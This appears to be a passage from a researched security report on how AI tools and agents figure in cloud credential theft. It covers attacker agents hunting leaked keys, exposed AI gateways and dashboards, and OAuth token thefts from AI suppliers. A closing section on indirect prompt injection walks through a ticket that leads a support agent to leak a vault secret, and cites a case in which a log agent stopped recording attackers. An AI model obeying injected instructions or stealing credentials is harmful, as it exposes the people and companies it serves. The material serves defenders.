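| Five minutes after the start | Began to take data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's secrets vault |
| During its requests to the vault | Had a batch of requests fail because they named the wrong API version, the dated format that the service expects; about 28 seconds later, succeeded with the same secrets and the correct version |

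The attacker used a secret that the application's owner had published by accident, and exploited no software flaw at any step. Entra ID accepted the secret, and the service principal had permission to read the vault. Revoking the secret would have prevented the sign-in, and a narrower permission would have kept the attacker from reading the vault even after the sign-in.

The 28-second correction matters because such errors have often slowed attackers down. A person might have had to read the error, look up the right version and change the request. Microsoft treats such sequences as signs of an agent, but a conventional script can also try several versions in turn.

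Sources differ on whether ARTEX carried out this theft. The sponsored article in Help Net Security presents it as part of a campaign built on ARTEX. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributes the five-minute case to agentic software in general rather than to ARTEX specifically. Microsoft's summary names ARTEX as the tool for the GitHub search but mentions only "agents" for what came afterwards. ARTEX is probably the tool used, but the case is stronger evidence about agents than about ARTEX.

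The five-minute figure also comes from a single observed case. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) states that it is not an average for the incidents Microsoft analysed. Attacks in which the agent found nothing, or only keys that no longer worked, would not produce a time.

The sponsored article claims that the time between a leak and its first abuse has changed, but Microsoft did not measure how long the secret had been public. It started timing when the agent began to search, and by then the secret might have been on GitHub for an hour or for three years. The case does show that an owner who waits for suspicious activity before revoking a leaked secret may have no time left to act.

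The same campaign reached other organisations. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that from 28 October a single network address used leaked application credentials to sign in to several customers' directories. In one case the intruders stole more credentials, took data from key vaults and storage accounts, and used the victim's Azure AI services. The attack would have worked on most of these victims even if they ran no AI. AI tools helped the attackers search faster, and in the last case the victim's AI services were another resource to steal.

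### How often a leak is only the suspected cause

Investigators can often show that an attacker used a valid credential but not where it came from. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an intrusion by a group that Microsoft calls Storm-3168, which controlled two service principals. The attackers used one for more than 300 successful operations over about 15.5 hours to map the victim's cloud environment. They used the other to attempt more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations in 35 minutes, and they deleted most of the storage accounts they targeted.

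Microsoft found that the client secret of one of these service principals had appeared in a public GitHub issue, a page where users report problems with a project. It could not confirm that the attackers got the secret there. That is plausible, but they could equally have taken it from an infected laptop.

In this intrusion, the attempts to delete the victim's databases failed because they used an unsupported API version, and nobody corrected the mistake. The agent in the five-minute case overcame the same kind of error in 28 seconds. The timing of the operations and the division of tasks suggest that Storm-3168 also used automation, so defenders cannot assume that an automated attacker will or won't correct such errors. Deletion protection also blocked some of the requests, although the identity behind them had broad permissions.

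### The FBI's alert

The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November 2026, according to Arete, a company that responds to security incidents. It reported that some intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

Microsoft had given the same figure in October for some of Storm-0940's attacks, and a Cloud Security Alliance report repeated it in late November. The three publications may describe the same intrusions, so they should not count as separate measurements. The stolen application credentials can explain the speed, but the failed password guessing cannot, because it never produced a working login. On 15 October Huntress saw an application in one customer's directory add itself to the highest administrator role.

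The FBI's three-hour figure is also not directly comparable with the eight minutes in the Sysdig case. The three hours start when the attacker first targets the victim, but the Sysdig attacker already had working keys when the eight minutes began.

### GitGuardian's test

GitGuardian separately tested how well an agent finds secrets. Its researchers planted nine credentials in the configuration files, commit history and side branches (parallel versions of the code) of a simulated GitHub repository, then had a version of ARTEX with no secret-scanning tool examine it. In some runs they told the agent to look for leaked credentials, and in others they asked only for a general security review.

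The agent found eight of the nine planted keys in every run in which it investigated. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt did not mention credentials. One of the planted keys was an AWS key that the researchers had added in one commit and removed in the next, and the agent recovered it from the commit history.

The agent needed only the ordinary commands that developers use to browse a project's past versions. GitGuardian has catalogued roughly 45 attack frameworks of this type, counting variants, and only four include a dedicated secret scanner, but the test suggests that the others can find secrets without one.

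The company sells secret detection, so it benefits if readers believe that attackers find every leak quickly. Its test was narrower than that, because the agent started with the right repository, whereas a real attacker must first find a useful one among millions. The result also excludes the runs in which the agent did not investigate. The researchers chose and placed the secrets in the simulated repository, and real leaks may be harder to recognise or may consist mostly of dead keys.

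The model also declined to use the credentials it found, so the test measures only discovery. That refusal offers limited reassurance, since ARTEX can run on models that no longer refuse. In the Microsoft case, an agent both found a secret and used it, but one theft doesn't show how often such searches succeed.

### Why deleting the secret is not enough

GitHub scans public repositories for secrets for free. According to Infobae, the scan covers the whole history, all branches, comments and discussions, and GitHub advises replacing an exposed credential immediately. Removing it from the files is not enough, because somebody may already have copied it. Short-lived credentials largely avoid this problem, but many applications still depend on secrets that last for months or years.

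Companies delay revoking leaked credentials partly because they do not know what will break. The same key may serve several applications, and the team that finds the leak may not run any of them. GitGuardian advises companies to work out which applications depend on a credential before they replace it, which takes time unless somebody has kept a record.

Revoking the leaked credential may also fail to remove the attacker. Some intruders in the ConnectWise campaign planted new secrets in customers' applications and set them to expire in 2028. Revoking the stolen credential would not have affected those secrets. GitGuardian therefore recommends searching the logs for new keys, accounts and roles that the exposed identity created.

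Restricting how a credential can be used can help before anyone notices that it has leaked. The network services company Cloudflare investigated an incident in which attackers obtained an API token linked to a compromised build pipeline. The token worked from any network address and had no rate limit. The attackers sent about 400 requests for copies of databases within an hour, although Cloudflare did not confirm that any of them returned data. Limiting the token to the pipeline's own addresses would have prevented the attackers from using it elsewhere.

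Suppose a developer at the invented firm copies the support agent's settings into a personal project on GitHub, including the secret the agent uses to sign in to the cloud account. She notices the mistake and deletes the secret in the next commit, but tells nobody. That evening an attacker's agent finds it in the commit history and signs in as the support agent, whose role can read the whole vault. By morning the firm has 31 credentials to replace, the leaked one and the 30 in the vault.

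## AI services left open to the internet

Attackers can steal a company's keys from a server that accepts requests from anyone on the internet, even if the company keeps every key out of GitHub. Model gateways, agent dashboards and application builders (web tools for assembling AI applications) are prone to this because staff use them over a network and the server stores the keys.

### How a private service becomes public

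OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's machine and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* explains that the assistant's control panel normally accepts connections only from that machine. The project's documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for connecting from elsewhere.

In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz of Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, describes a quicker method that many users choose. To reach their assistant from anywhere, they rent a cloud server and set the panel to listen on all its network connections. The software treats only local connections as secure, so it blocks the page. To get around the block, some users change one setting to turn off the check on which device is connecting. Others install a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from outside and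 passes them to the panel. Those requests then appear to come from the same machine, which can let anyone open the panel without logging in.

Users who change the setting still need a password or token, but OpenClaw accepted a one-letter token. Versions released under the project's earlier names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, could run without a login, and Cruz found that people were still installing Moltbot after OpenClaw had replaced it.

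Amazon found similar carelessness in business software when it studied a campaign against AI services in October 2026. Columbus Post reports that the attackers tried default administrator passwords, unfinished installations, exposed configuration files and known software flaws. One flaw, in versions of the application builder Langflow before 1.3.0, let anyone who could reach the server run code on it without logging in. In May 2025, 17 months before the campaign, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had listed the flaw as one that attackers were using. Another flaw, in RAGFlow, which connects models to a company's documents, worked only for users who had logged in, but that is little protection if the administrator's password is still the default.

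### What one server holds

A gateway holds the keys to every model provider the company uses, whereas an ordinary web application may hold little more than the password to its own database. Microsoft (2026) analysed an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. The attacker's code read the settings of the running program and picked out the provider keys, the gateway's own master key, database connection details and the login for its web interface. It then tried several ways of sending them out, in case the network blocked one.

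Brandefense, a security vendor, says an attacker who can run code on a gateway gets all of this without moving to another system or gaining further privileges. It adds that a retrieval engine such as RAGFlow stores provider keys and database connections alongside an index of the company's documents. An agent dashboard may also let an intruder use the agent's tools to do anything the agent can do in a mailbox or code repository.

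Most provider keys only let a thief run models. A gateway that uses models hosted on the company's own cloud platform is an exception, because its credential for those models belongs to the cloud account. If that credential permits only model calls, the thief still gets only model usage. But the attacker in the Sysdig case started with keys that the victim had probably created for calling models, and the account's wider permissions gave the attacker a way to gain administrator rights.

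An intruder can also reach the cloud account through the machine that runs the AI service. Programs on a cloud virtual machine get the temporary credentials of the machine's role from a metadata service, an internal address that outsiders cannot reach. Some flaws let an attacker make a web application fetch an address they choose and return the result, so the attacker can get the role's credentials without running any code on the machine. Amazon saw the campaign's agents attempt this.

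AWS's newer metadata service, IMDSv2, requires a program to obtain a session token before it can read metadata. Most flaws of this type do not let an attacker obtain that token. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* reports that Amazon recommended making IMDSv2 mandatory and keeping long-term keys out of application settings. Amazon was responding to research by the security firm Arctic Wolf on attackers who used an AI tool derived from ARTEX, the attack framework described in the previous section. Amazon said the attackers had taken credentials from customers' compromised applications and used them to enter the customers' AWS accounts.

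Suppose the invented firm puts its model gateway on a public address so that a contractor can test it, and doesn't change the default password. The gateway holds three provider keys, two for outside model companies and one for the cloud platform's own models. A stranger who logs in can run up bills with all three. If the cloud credential has the same general read permission as the support agent's role, the stranger can also read the 12 buckets and the 30 secrets in the vault.

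### Why attackers steal model usage

Attackers were stealing access to models before companies had many agents to attack. SC Media's *'LLM hijacking' of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* describes a test the security company Permiso began in June 2024. Permiso set up access to models hosted on Bedrock and deliberately published the AWS key on GitHub. Attackers tried the key within minutes, but heavy use began only about 40 days later, when the account processed more than 75,000 prompts in two days. Most of the prompts were sexual role-play with invented characters, which suggested somebody was running a chatbot service at Permiso's expense.

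AWS objected that the researchers had deliberately ignored good security practice. It had notified Permiso about the leaked key on the day the key appeared. The test therefore shows what thieves do with a key that its owner leaves working, but gives little evidence of how often that happens.

Attackers now have more uses for stolen access to AI models. Fishbein (2026), in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, writes that commercial models have become useful at several stages of an attack, and that some malicious programs call one while they run. Another use is distillation, or training one model on another's answers. OpenCode, a maker of AI coding tools, said distillation was the motive for an attack on 16 October 2026 on the console where it manages its users' provider keys. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026)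 reports that users found charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, all for model usage. OpenCode told users to replace their keys but did not disclose how the attackers got in, so outsiders cannot tell which control failed.

### Amazon's decoy servers

Amazon's MadPot, a worldwide network of decoy servers, captured requests from attackers' AI agents from 3 October to 5 November 2026. AWS says the requests contained the agents' operating memory from campaigns that attackers ran on ARTEX. Amazon published its findings on 13 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

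Some of the decoys looked like popular services for reaching language models, and the agents sent them requests as if they were real. The agents probably disclosed so much because a language model keeps no memory between requests, so an agent has to send it the instructions and notes each time. An agent that used a decoy as its model would have given Amazon its orders, its list of targets and its account of what it had already done.

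The records listed hundreds of targets, including gateways (LiteLLM, One API and Veloera), application builders (Dify and FastGPT), and chat interfaces such as Open WebUI. The attackers prioritized gateways that could hold keys for several providers.

The agents in the main campaign searched for exposed services, extracted the keys, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool. They used the pooled keys to make the model requests they needed to find more keys. This can continue only while the agents find new keys faster than owners revoke the old ones or providers cut them off, so prompt revocation reduces the attackers' access to models as well as the victim's bill.

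Cybernews reports that the operators also told the agents to work through countries in a fixed sequence, prioritize companies' production sites over personal projects, and grade each stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could access. Some instructions excluded government domains and targets in mainland China. Amazon attributed the campaigns with moderate confidence to several groups linked to China, citing the language of the prompts, time-zone settings, choice of targets, and tools.

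Amazon warned that the attackers had not necessarily breached every target in the records. Its evidence is the agents' own notes, and it could not verify every outcome they described. An agent can record a target it only scanned, or report a success that did not happen. Amazon published the findings so that the targeted organisations could investigate, and notified AWS customers who might be affected.

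Some services had a password that was never changed, some had an unfinished installation, and others were missing an update. The main target was model usage. The agents also tried to reach metadata services, which shows that they were looking for routes into cloud accounts, but the published reports do not confirm that any attempt succeeded.

Attackers leave their own services open too. TechRadar reports that Censys, which scans the internet for exposed systems, found 1,465 machines with exposed ARTEX consoles.

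### The theft from METR

The METR key mentioned in the previous section came from an exposed agent dashboard. According to METR's own account, published on 31 August (METR, 2026), one of its researchers was running agents on a personal Amazon virtual machine in March 2026, using a METR key for publicly available models. The researcher had deliberately made the dashboard reachable from the internet, behind a Google login.

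The dashboard was "vibe-coded", meaning someone built it largely by asking an AI model to write the code. It had a fail-open flaw, which lets everyone in when the login check fails. The flaw disabled the login without warning, and the dashboard stayed open to the public for several days.

METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. After finding the dashboard, the attacker asked an agent for its provider key and got it. The attacker also added an SSH key to the machine so that they could still log in if someone fixed the dashboard. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits, which the provider had given METR for free.

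METR did not notice the misuse sooner because its evaluations also use large volumes of model output and often produce errors about usage limits, many of them spurious. METR was not paying for the usage, so it did not see a rising bill. Seemant Sehgal, chief executive of the security firm BreachLock, advises companies to set spending caps with their model providers, but METR says that no such cap was available for keys like this one at the time. It has since added spending alerts where it can.

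The most obvious missing control was a login that blocks all access when it fails. METR also lacked clear rules about putting its credentials on machines it did not manage, and it tightened those rules afterwards. The attacker appears to have gained only use of the models. Calif, METR's security consultant, checked the findings, and METR found no compromise beyond the one API key. The SSH key gave the attacker lasting access to the researcher's personal machine. On a company machine with a cloud role, it would also have given the attacker a route into the cloud account. The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026) notes that nobody has linked the attack to a known group.

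In May, attackers who seemed to want money and may have wanted access to advanced models began a longer campaign against METR. They used agents to look for flaws in its public services, tried stolen passwords and attempted to phish staff. At about the same time, METR had mistakenly left a database open to queries through its public website for reading AI transcripts. The queries were meant to return only public data, but a bug could have exposed unpublished results, including some from sensitive models that should not have been in that database.

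The attackers probed this entry point in passing, and METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. METR took the service offline as a precaution, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent researcher later found and reported it. METR now runs its public applications separately from its internal systems.

### OpenClaw's control panels

In February, MITRE (2026) investigated several security problems in OpenClaw, an AI agent. In the case dated 25 January, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet. Through them, the researcher read credentials for connected applications from the agent's configuration file, and also used the chat window to make the agent run its skills and gained root access (full control) inside its container. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*,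 a copy of MITRE's ATLAS case study, classifies this as an exercise.

Counts of exposed panels rose quickly after that, though the scanning companies measured different things. SiliconANGLE (2026) and *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) both report figures from the security company SecurityScorecard.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Exposed instances | Basis of the count |
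|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Instances identified as of that day |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | More than 30,000 | Distinct instances over the whole period |
| Reported 9 February | SiliconANGLE | 28,663 | Unique network addresses |
| Reported 12 February | Constantinescu | More than 135,000 | Internet-facing instances |

None of these totals measures how many panels a stranger could open and use. Censys found that most of the panels it saw required a token. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 of its 28,663 addresses (about 45 per cent) as vulnerable to remote code execution, yet it classed 63 per cent of deployments as exploitable. The companies also disagree about the cause. SecurityScorecard says OpenClaw's panel listens on all network connections by default, whereas Censys says it listens only locally and Cruz says the installer prompts the user to choose.

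Cruz quotes the operators of a decoy panel, who saw the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried to inject instructions into the assistant, while the more sophisticated ones ignored it and attacked the underlying software. Cheek (2026), who works for the security vendor Flare, reports in *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* that several groups began exploiting OpenClaw within 72 hours of its widespread adoption, and lists exposed administrative panels among their methods.

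In the January case, the panel needed an effective login or no exposure to the internet. MITRE's mitigations for the credential theft restrict the agent's permissions, which would limit what an intruder could collect but would not keep the intruder out. The researcher gained much more than use of the model, because the credentials opened other applications. MITRE does not report access to a cloud account, but an OpenClaw user who had connected a cloud account would have exposed it in the same way.

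Keeping the panel off the internet does not remove all the risk. MITRE also describes a flaw, reported on 1 February, that let a malicious web page reach an OpenClaw panel through the user's own browser after one click on a link. The page could then change the agent's settings, turn off requests for user confirmation and run commands on the machine outside the agent's sandbox.

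## Delegated access from connected AI applications

The exposed gateways and dashboards described so far ran on machines that the victims or their staff controlled. Other AI applications run on a supplier's machines and reach a customer's mail, documents or code through an OAuth grant. The supplier stores its customers' tokens, so an attacker who breaches the supplier can read many companies' data without attacking any of them directly.

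### From consent to lasting access

Suppose a salesperson at the invented firm signs up for an AI assistant that prepares her for meetings. It needs her work mail and calendar, which are in Google Workspace, Google's office software for companies. The grant comes about in five steps:

1. The assistant's website sends her browser to Google with the assistant's identifier and a list of the scopes it wants, such as reading mail.
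2. Google checks her password and second factor, then shows her the scopes, and she approves them.
3. Google sends her browser back to the assistant's website with a code that works once and soon expires.
4. The assistant's server sends Google the code and its own client secret, and receives an access token and a refresh token.
5. The server reads her mail with the access token. When that token expires, the server presents the refresh token and its client secret and gets a new one.

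The salesperson takes part only in the first three steps. The server can repeat step 5 while she is asleep, without another second-factor check. A stolen access token works until it expires. Using a stolen refresh token usually requires the client secret too, but the supplier's server uses both, so an intruder there may find them together.

According to Microsoft documentation quoted in a Microsoft Tech Community thread, a refresh token is tied to a user and an application but not to a particular service. The application can use it to get access tokens for any service the grant covers.

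Changing the password may not end the grant. Google revokes tokens that include access to mail, according to its *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. When Google introduced this rule, Winser and Chun exempted applications that customers had installed from its business software marketplace. A grant for the calendar alone stays valid, according to *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid*, a support page from Nylas, which connects applications to mail and calendars.

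According to Microsoft's *Refresh tokens*, every type of refresh token stays valid when a password expires. When the user changes the password, Microsoft revokes some tokens held by applications that cannot keep a client secret, such as those on the user's phone, but tokens issued to a supplier's server that has a client secret stay valid.

Access to a company's cloud platform can be easier to limit. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) describes a Google setting that makes Google Cloud users log in again after a chosen period. It also ends refresh tokens that include access to the platform. Without the setting, those tokens could last until the user withdrew access or the application left them unused for six months.

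A password reset revokes stolen OAuth tokens for most Google grants that include mail. Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain*, an article by a vendor of protection for Google Workspace, is therefore too broad when it states that stolen tokens survive password resets. But users have no reason to change their passwords when the theft happened at a supplier.

### Why assistants ask for broad scopes

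A conventional add-on has a fixed job, so its developer knows which data it needs, but an assistant's job changes with every request. If the salesperson asks it to find a signed contract, check its end date and invite the customer to a call, it needs access to her documents, mail and calendar. Its developer cannot predict the next request, and each later consent screen interrupts the user, so they have good reason to ask for every permission at the start.

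Permission to read mail usually covers the whole mailbox, including old messages in which colleagues shared passwords. A coding assistant likewise needs access to the repository, which includes any keys developers left in it.

Some suppliers, such as Composio, sell connections between developers' agents and other companies' applications. Composio's Shared Connections product gives every agent on a team access through a single connection. A shared connection needs enough permission for the agent that requires the most, so the other agents get more access than they need.

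### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, stored tokens that connected Drift to customers' accounts in other services, mainly Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025 and downloaded code from it. The intruder then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. The Hacker News (2025) reported that nobody knew how the intruder had got into the GitHub account.

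Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder stole data from customers from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruder exported Salesforce records in bulk and searched them for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google concluded that the main aim was to collect credentials. An attacker with a chatbot's access to sales records could therefore use credentials found there to enter a cloud account.

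Cloudflare (2025) published the most detailed account by a victim:

| Date in August 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | The intruder signed in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the stolen credential and listed the kinds of record in it |
| 13 and 14 | The intruder studied how Cloudflare organises support cases, counted its accounts and users, and checked the limits on requests |
| 16 | The intruder counted the support cases |
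| 17 | From a new network address, the intruder exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job |
| 20 | Salesloft revoked Drift's Salesforce connections for all customers |
| 23 | Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare |

Cloudflare's customers sometimes paste credentials into support cases. The company found 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all, and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

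The most often quoted number of victims, 700, is best read as the number of companies that were exposed. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* attributes it to Larsen, who told the news site CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted organizations". The report he wrote with his colleagues gives no total. Cloudflare refers to hundreds of companies, and The Hacker News counted 22 that had confirmed an impact by September.

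Google found that the intruder had also used Drift tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce records were untouched but that Drift's mail connection had exposed one mailbox.

In its first notice, on 20 August, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Salesloft also replaced the client keys it managed, which made the stolen OAuth tokens useless. Customers who had connected Drift with an API key had to revoke that key themselves.

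### The Vercel breach

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies, which store settings and keys with it as environment variables. In April 2026, Vercel (2026) reported that an intruder had read some of those variables. The attack had started at Context.ai, a small company whose AI tool one Vercel employee used.

According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the company released a set of office tools in June 2025 in which AI agents built documents and could act in the user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, although Vercel itself was not a customer.

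In March 2026 Context.ai found and stopped an intruder in its AWS environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the product down. Context.ai did not conclude until 19 April, after Vercel had sent it information, that the intruder had probably also stolen users' OAuth tokens and had apparently used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

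According to Vercel, the intruder then took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there entered an internal environment. The intruder listed and decrypted variables there that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel advised customers to treat any keys or database passwords among them as exposed. It first identified a limited group of affected customers and found a small number more in a wider review, but gave no total. It closed the incident on 16 October.

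Vercel does not explain how the intruder used a token, which doesn't contain the user's password, to take control of an account. If the grant included access to email, the intruder could plausibly have requested a password reset or sign-in link for another service and read the message, but neither company confirms this. Neither explains how Vercel first noticed the intrusion.

Vercel stresses that the compromise at Context.ai may have affected hundreds of users in many organisations, while Context.ai stresses that Vercel's own settings let an employee grant such broad permissions. Both accounts can be true. Requiring an administrator to approve new applications might have prevented the grant, whatever happened at Context.ai. The security firm Trend Micro traces the breach back to a credential-stealing program called Lumma Stealer that infected Context.ai in about February 2026, but neither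 company mentions the infection in its statement.

### The Composio breach

Context.ai held tokens as a by-product of its office tools, whereas holding them is central to Composio's business. Composio (2026) disclosed on 21 May that an intruder had got into its internal systems.

The intruder tried many combinations of attacks, which Composio believes a language model generated, and gained a foothold in an internal AI tool that monitored the company's infrastructure and reported failed connections. From there the intruder reached the automated systems that repair those connections, registered malicious tool definitions, and was then able to run code in the sandbox where Composio carries out customers' tool calls. Compromising the AI tool thus led to access to customers' accounts.

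Composio lists 5,042 leaked connections, including 5,001 to GitHub and 12 to Gmail. Many of the rest were its own test accounts. The leaked connections were about 0.3 per cent of its active connections, which implies that it had roughly 1.7 million.

The intruder probably also had access to 5,241 Composio API keys. Customers' software uses these keys to act through its users' connections, so anyone who stole a key could do the same. Composio could not confirm which keys the intruder had taken. It deleted every key created before the night of 22 May, which broke the applications of customers who had not replaced theirs.

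The keys might also have given direct access to tokens. On 22 April, Composio had started hiding access and refresh tokens in its responses to customers' software, but only for connections that used Composio's own OAuth settings (Composio, 2026). After the breach, it hid access tokens for all accounts.

The intruder used Composio employees' stolen Gmail tokens to get into other internal systems through magic links, which are emailed links that log in whoever opens them. A leaked GitHub token also gave access to Composio's production code. The company disguised its code to make it harder for the intruder to find flaws, and took its dashboard offline while it changed the login system.

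Composio told customers to check their GitHub activity from a period of about eight hours on the morning of 21 May. It published its first notice later that day, but did not explain in the notice or its updates what alerted staff to the intruder.

Many people whose tokens leaked had probably never dealt with Composio directly. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports that the breach affected the GitHub tokens of a small number of Hyperagent customers, because Hyperagent used Composio to connect to outside services. Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation* says Composio first indicated that Hatz was unaffected, then late on 23 May recommended that all users replace their keys and reset their connections. Hatz disabled the integrations, and the documentation company Mintlify also ended its own.

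### What has changed since Drift

The same method still worked in June 2026. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) describes how an intruder used a stolen GitHub access token to add code to the service that connects Klue, which supplies software for tracking competitors, to its customers' applications. The code collected OAuth tokens. FINRA, which oversees American brokerages, reports in its *Cybersecurity Alert* that the affected platforms included Salesforce, SharePoint, Google Drive and Slack, and that the thief used the stolen data for extortion.

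The response to the Klue theft was faster than in the Drift case, where the thefts began 12 days before Salesloft revoked the tokens. Salesforce warned Klue on 12 June, the day after the intruder collected the tokens, and Klue replaced its OAuth credentials that morning. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and the Klue thief may have been easier to notice, since ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* reports nearly 1,000 data requests in 15 minutes. Despite the faster response, the copying lasted more than six hours in some networks, and the victims included the security companies Huntress and Recorded Future.

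Suppliers have improved their defences mostly after their own breaches. Salesloft stopped using personal access tokens for GitHub after the Drift thefts. Klue blocked them only after an intruder used one against it, ten months after the Drift thefts became public.

Composio changed how it handles its customers' tokens. In *Two questions every security review asks us*, O'Leary (2026) writes for the company that it encrypts tokens under a separate key for each project and decrypts a token only for the call that needs it. Each call runs in its own container, which is deleted afterwards. The containers matter at least as much as the encryption, because any system that makes tool calls has to decrypt tokens, and the May intruder could run code where Composio made those calls. An intruder who controls one container should find only the credential for its call.

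Customers can also keep the encryption keys in their own cloud account, which lets them disable every stored credential without waiting for Composio. Composio sets this up individually, so most customers probably still rely on Composio's keys.

### Whether an agent and an intruder look alike

Help Net Security's article also argues that an agent with too much access can take the same steps as an attacker. It might open a mailbox it does not need, find a password there and use it elsewhere. If the agent's activity also looked like an attacker's in the logs, monitoring would be of little use.

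The Drift theft partly supports that worry. The intruder signed in to Salesforce as the Drift integration with a valid credential, and Cloudflare began its response only after others had notified it. But the intruder's activity in the logs differed from normal Drift activity. Salesloft states that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of network addresses, while the intruder used rented servers and Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The intruder's requests also carried unfamiliar software names, and the intruder spent days counting records and learning how Cloudflare organised them, which an established integration has little reason to do.

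These signs would be weaker if the connected application were an agent. An agent summarising a year of complaints may well look up the record types, count the cases and export them all. Software names are easy to fake. Network addresses help when a thief uses the token from another machine, but the Composio intruder could run code inside the supplier's systems, so requests could come from the supplier's usual addresses.

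Salesforce's logs can show sign-ins by a connected application and the queries it ran. Larsen and colleagues found that the Drift intruder deleted export jobs without affecting these logs, and Cloudflare could reconstruct the theft from what remained. The logs do not show whether a user had asked for the data.

The supplier may have part of that answer. O'Leary writes that Composio records which tool ran, when, for which user and whether it succeeded. By default, the company also stores full requests and responses for up to a year. A call made with a stolen token outside Composio would leave no such record, so a customer could spot it by checking Google or Salesforce logs for requests missing from Composio's.

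That comparison fails if the intruder sends requests through the supplier's own system, because the supplier would record those too. It also requires logs from two companies, and Cloudflare warns that logs of traffic between third parties can be difficult to capture.

Suppose the supplier of the salesperson's assistant reports a breach, and Google's log shows that the assistant opened 400 of her messages one night. If the supplier's log shows a task she had scheduled for that night, the reading was probably legitimate. If it shows no task, somebody else probably used the token, and the firm must replace every credential in those messages. If the supplier kept no log, the firm cannot tell whether the reading was legitimate and should still replace the credentials.

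## Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in an email, support ticket, web page or file that a model reads while working for somebody else. An attacker who can get a company's own agent to make requests this way doesn't need to obtain a credential or find a server to log in to, unlike the attackers in the thefts described so far.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

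Web developers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a website form, and a badly written site runs them. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so the database treats the input only as a value to store or look up.

The software around a language model joins the developer's rules, the user's request and the text that tools return into one sequence, and the model computes its output from all of it. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give a retrieved email less weight than the user's request. This training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but the model may still follow them. Reddy and Gujral (2025) add in *EchoLeak* that software cannot check free-form language as strictly as it checks structured input,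 such as a date or an account number.

A filter that removed every instruction would also remove the many legitimate ones in customers' messages. When a customer asks a support agent to send an invoice to a new address, for example, the agent's job is to act on that instruction. The agent has to judge which requests the sender is allowed to make, and attackers write their text to pass that judgement.

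### One ticket to the support agent

The email attack on the invented firm's support agent, classified earlier, would also work through a ticket. For example, an attacker could open one about a failed payment.

1. Below the complaint, the attacker adds a paragraph that looks like a note from the firm's engineers. It asks whoever handles the ticket to look up a cloud key and include it in the reply.
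2. The software adds the whole ticket to the agent's context, after the firm's rules and the request to answer new tickets.
3. The model chooses its next tool call. Without the extra paragraph it would have searched the help articles, but now it asks the vault for a secret.
4. The software runs the call with the agent's own role. The cloud account checks whether that role may read the vault, finds that it may, and returns the secret.
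5. The secret is now in the context as well. The agent writes it into the reply, and the ticket system sends the reply to the attacker.

Nothing in the request in step 4 shows that a stranger's text prompted it.

An attack like this needs three conditions:

- **Untrusted input.** The agent reads text that the attacker can write or change.
- **A useful permission.** The agent can do something that the attacker cannot.
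- **An effect the attacker can benefit from.** The result reaches the attacker or changes something in the attacker's favour.

Willison (2025) uses the name "lethal trifecta" for a narrower version that combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. His version covers data theft, but an attacker can also benefit without receiving any data. The security company Check Point described one such case to the French technology site Clubic, which reported it in *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*. Attackers wrote instructions into the headers of their web requests. An agent reading a company's security logs followed those instructions and stopped recording the attackers' activity. Check Point did not name the company, so outsiders cannot verify the account.

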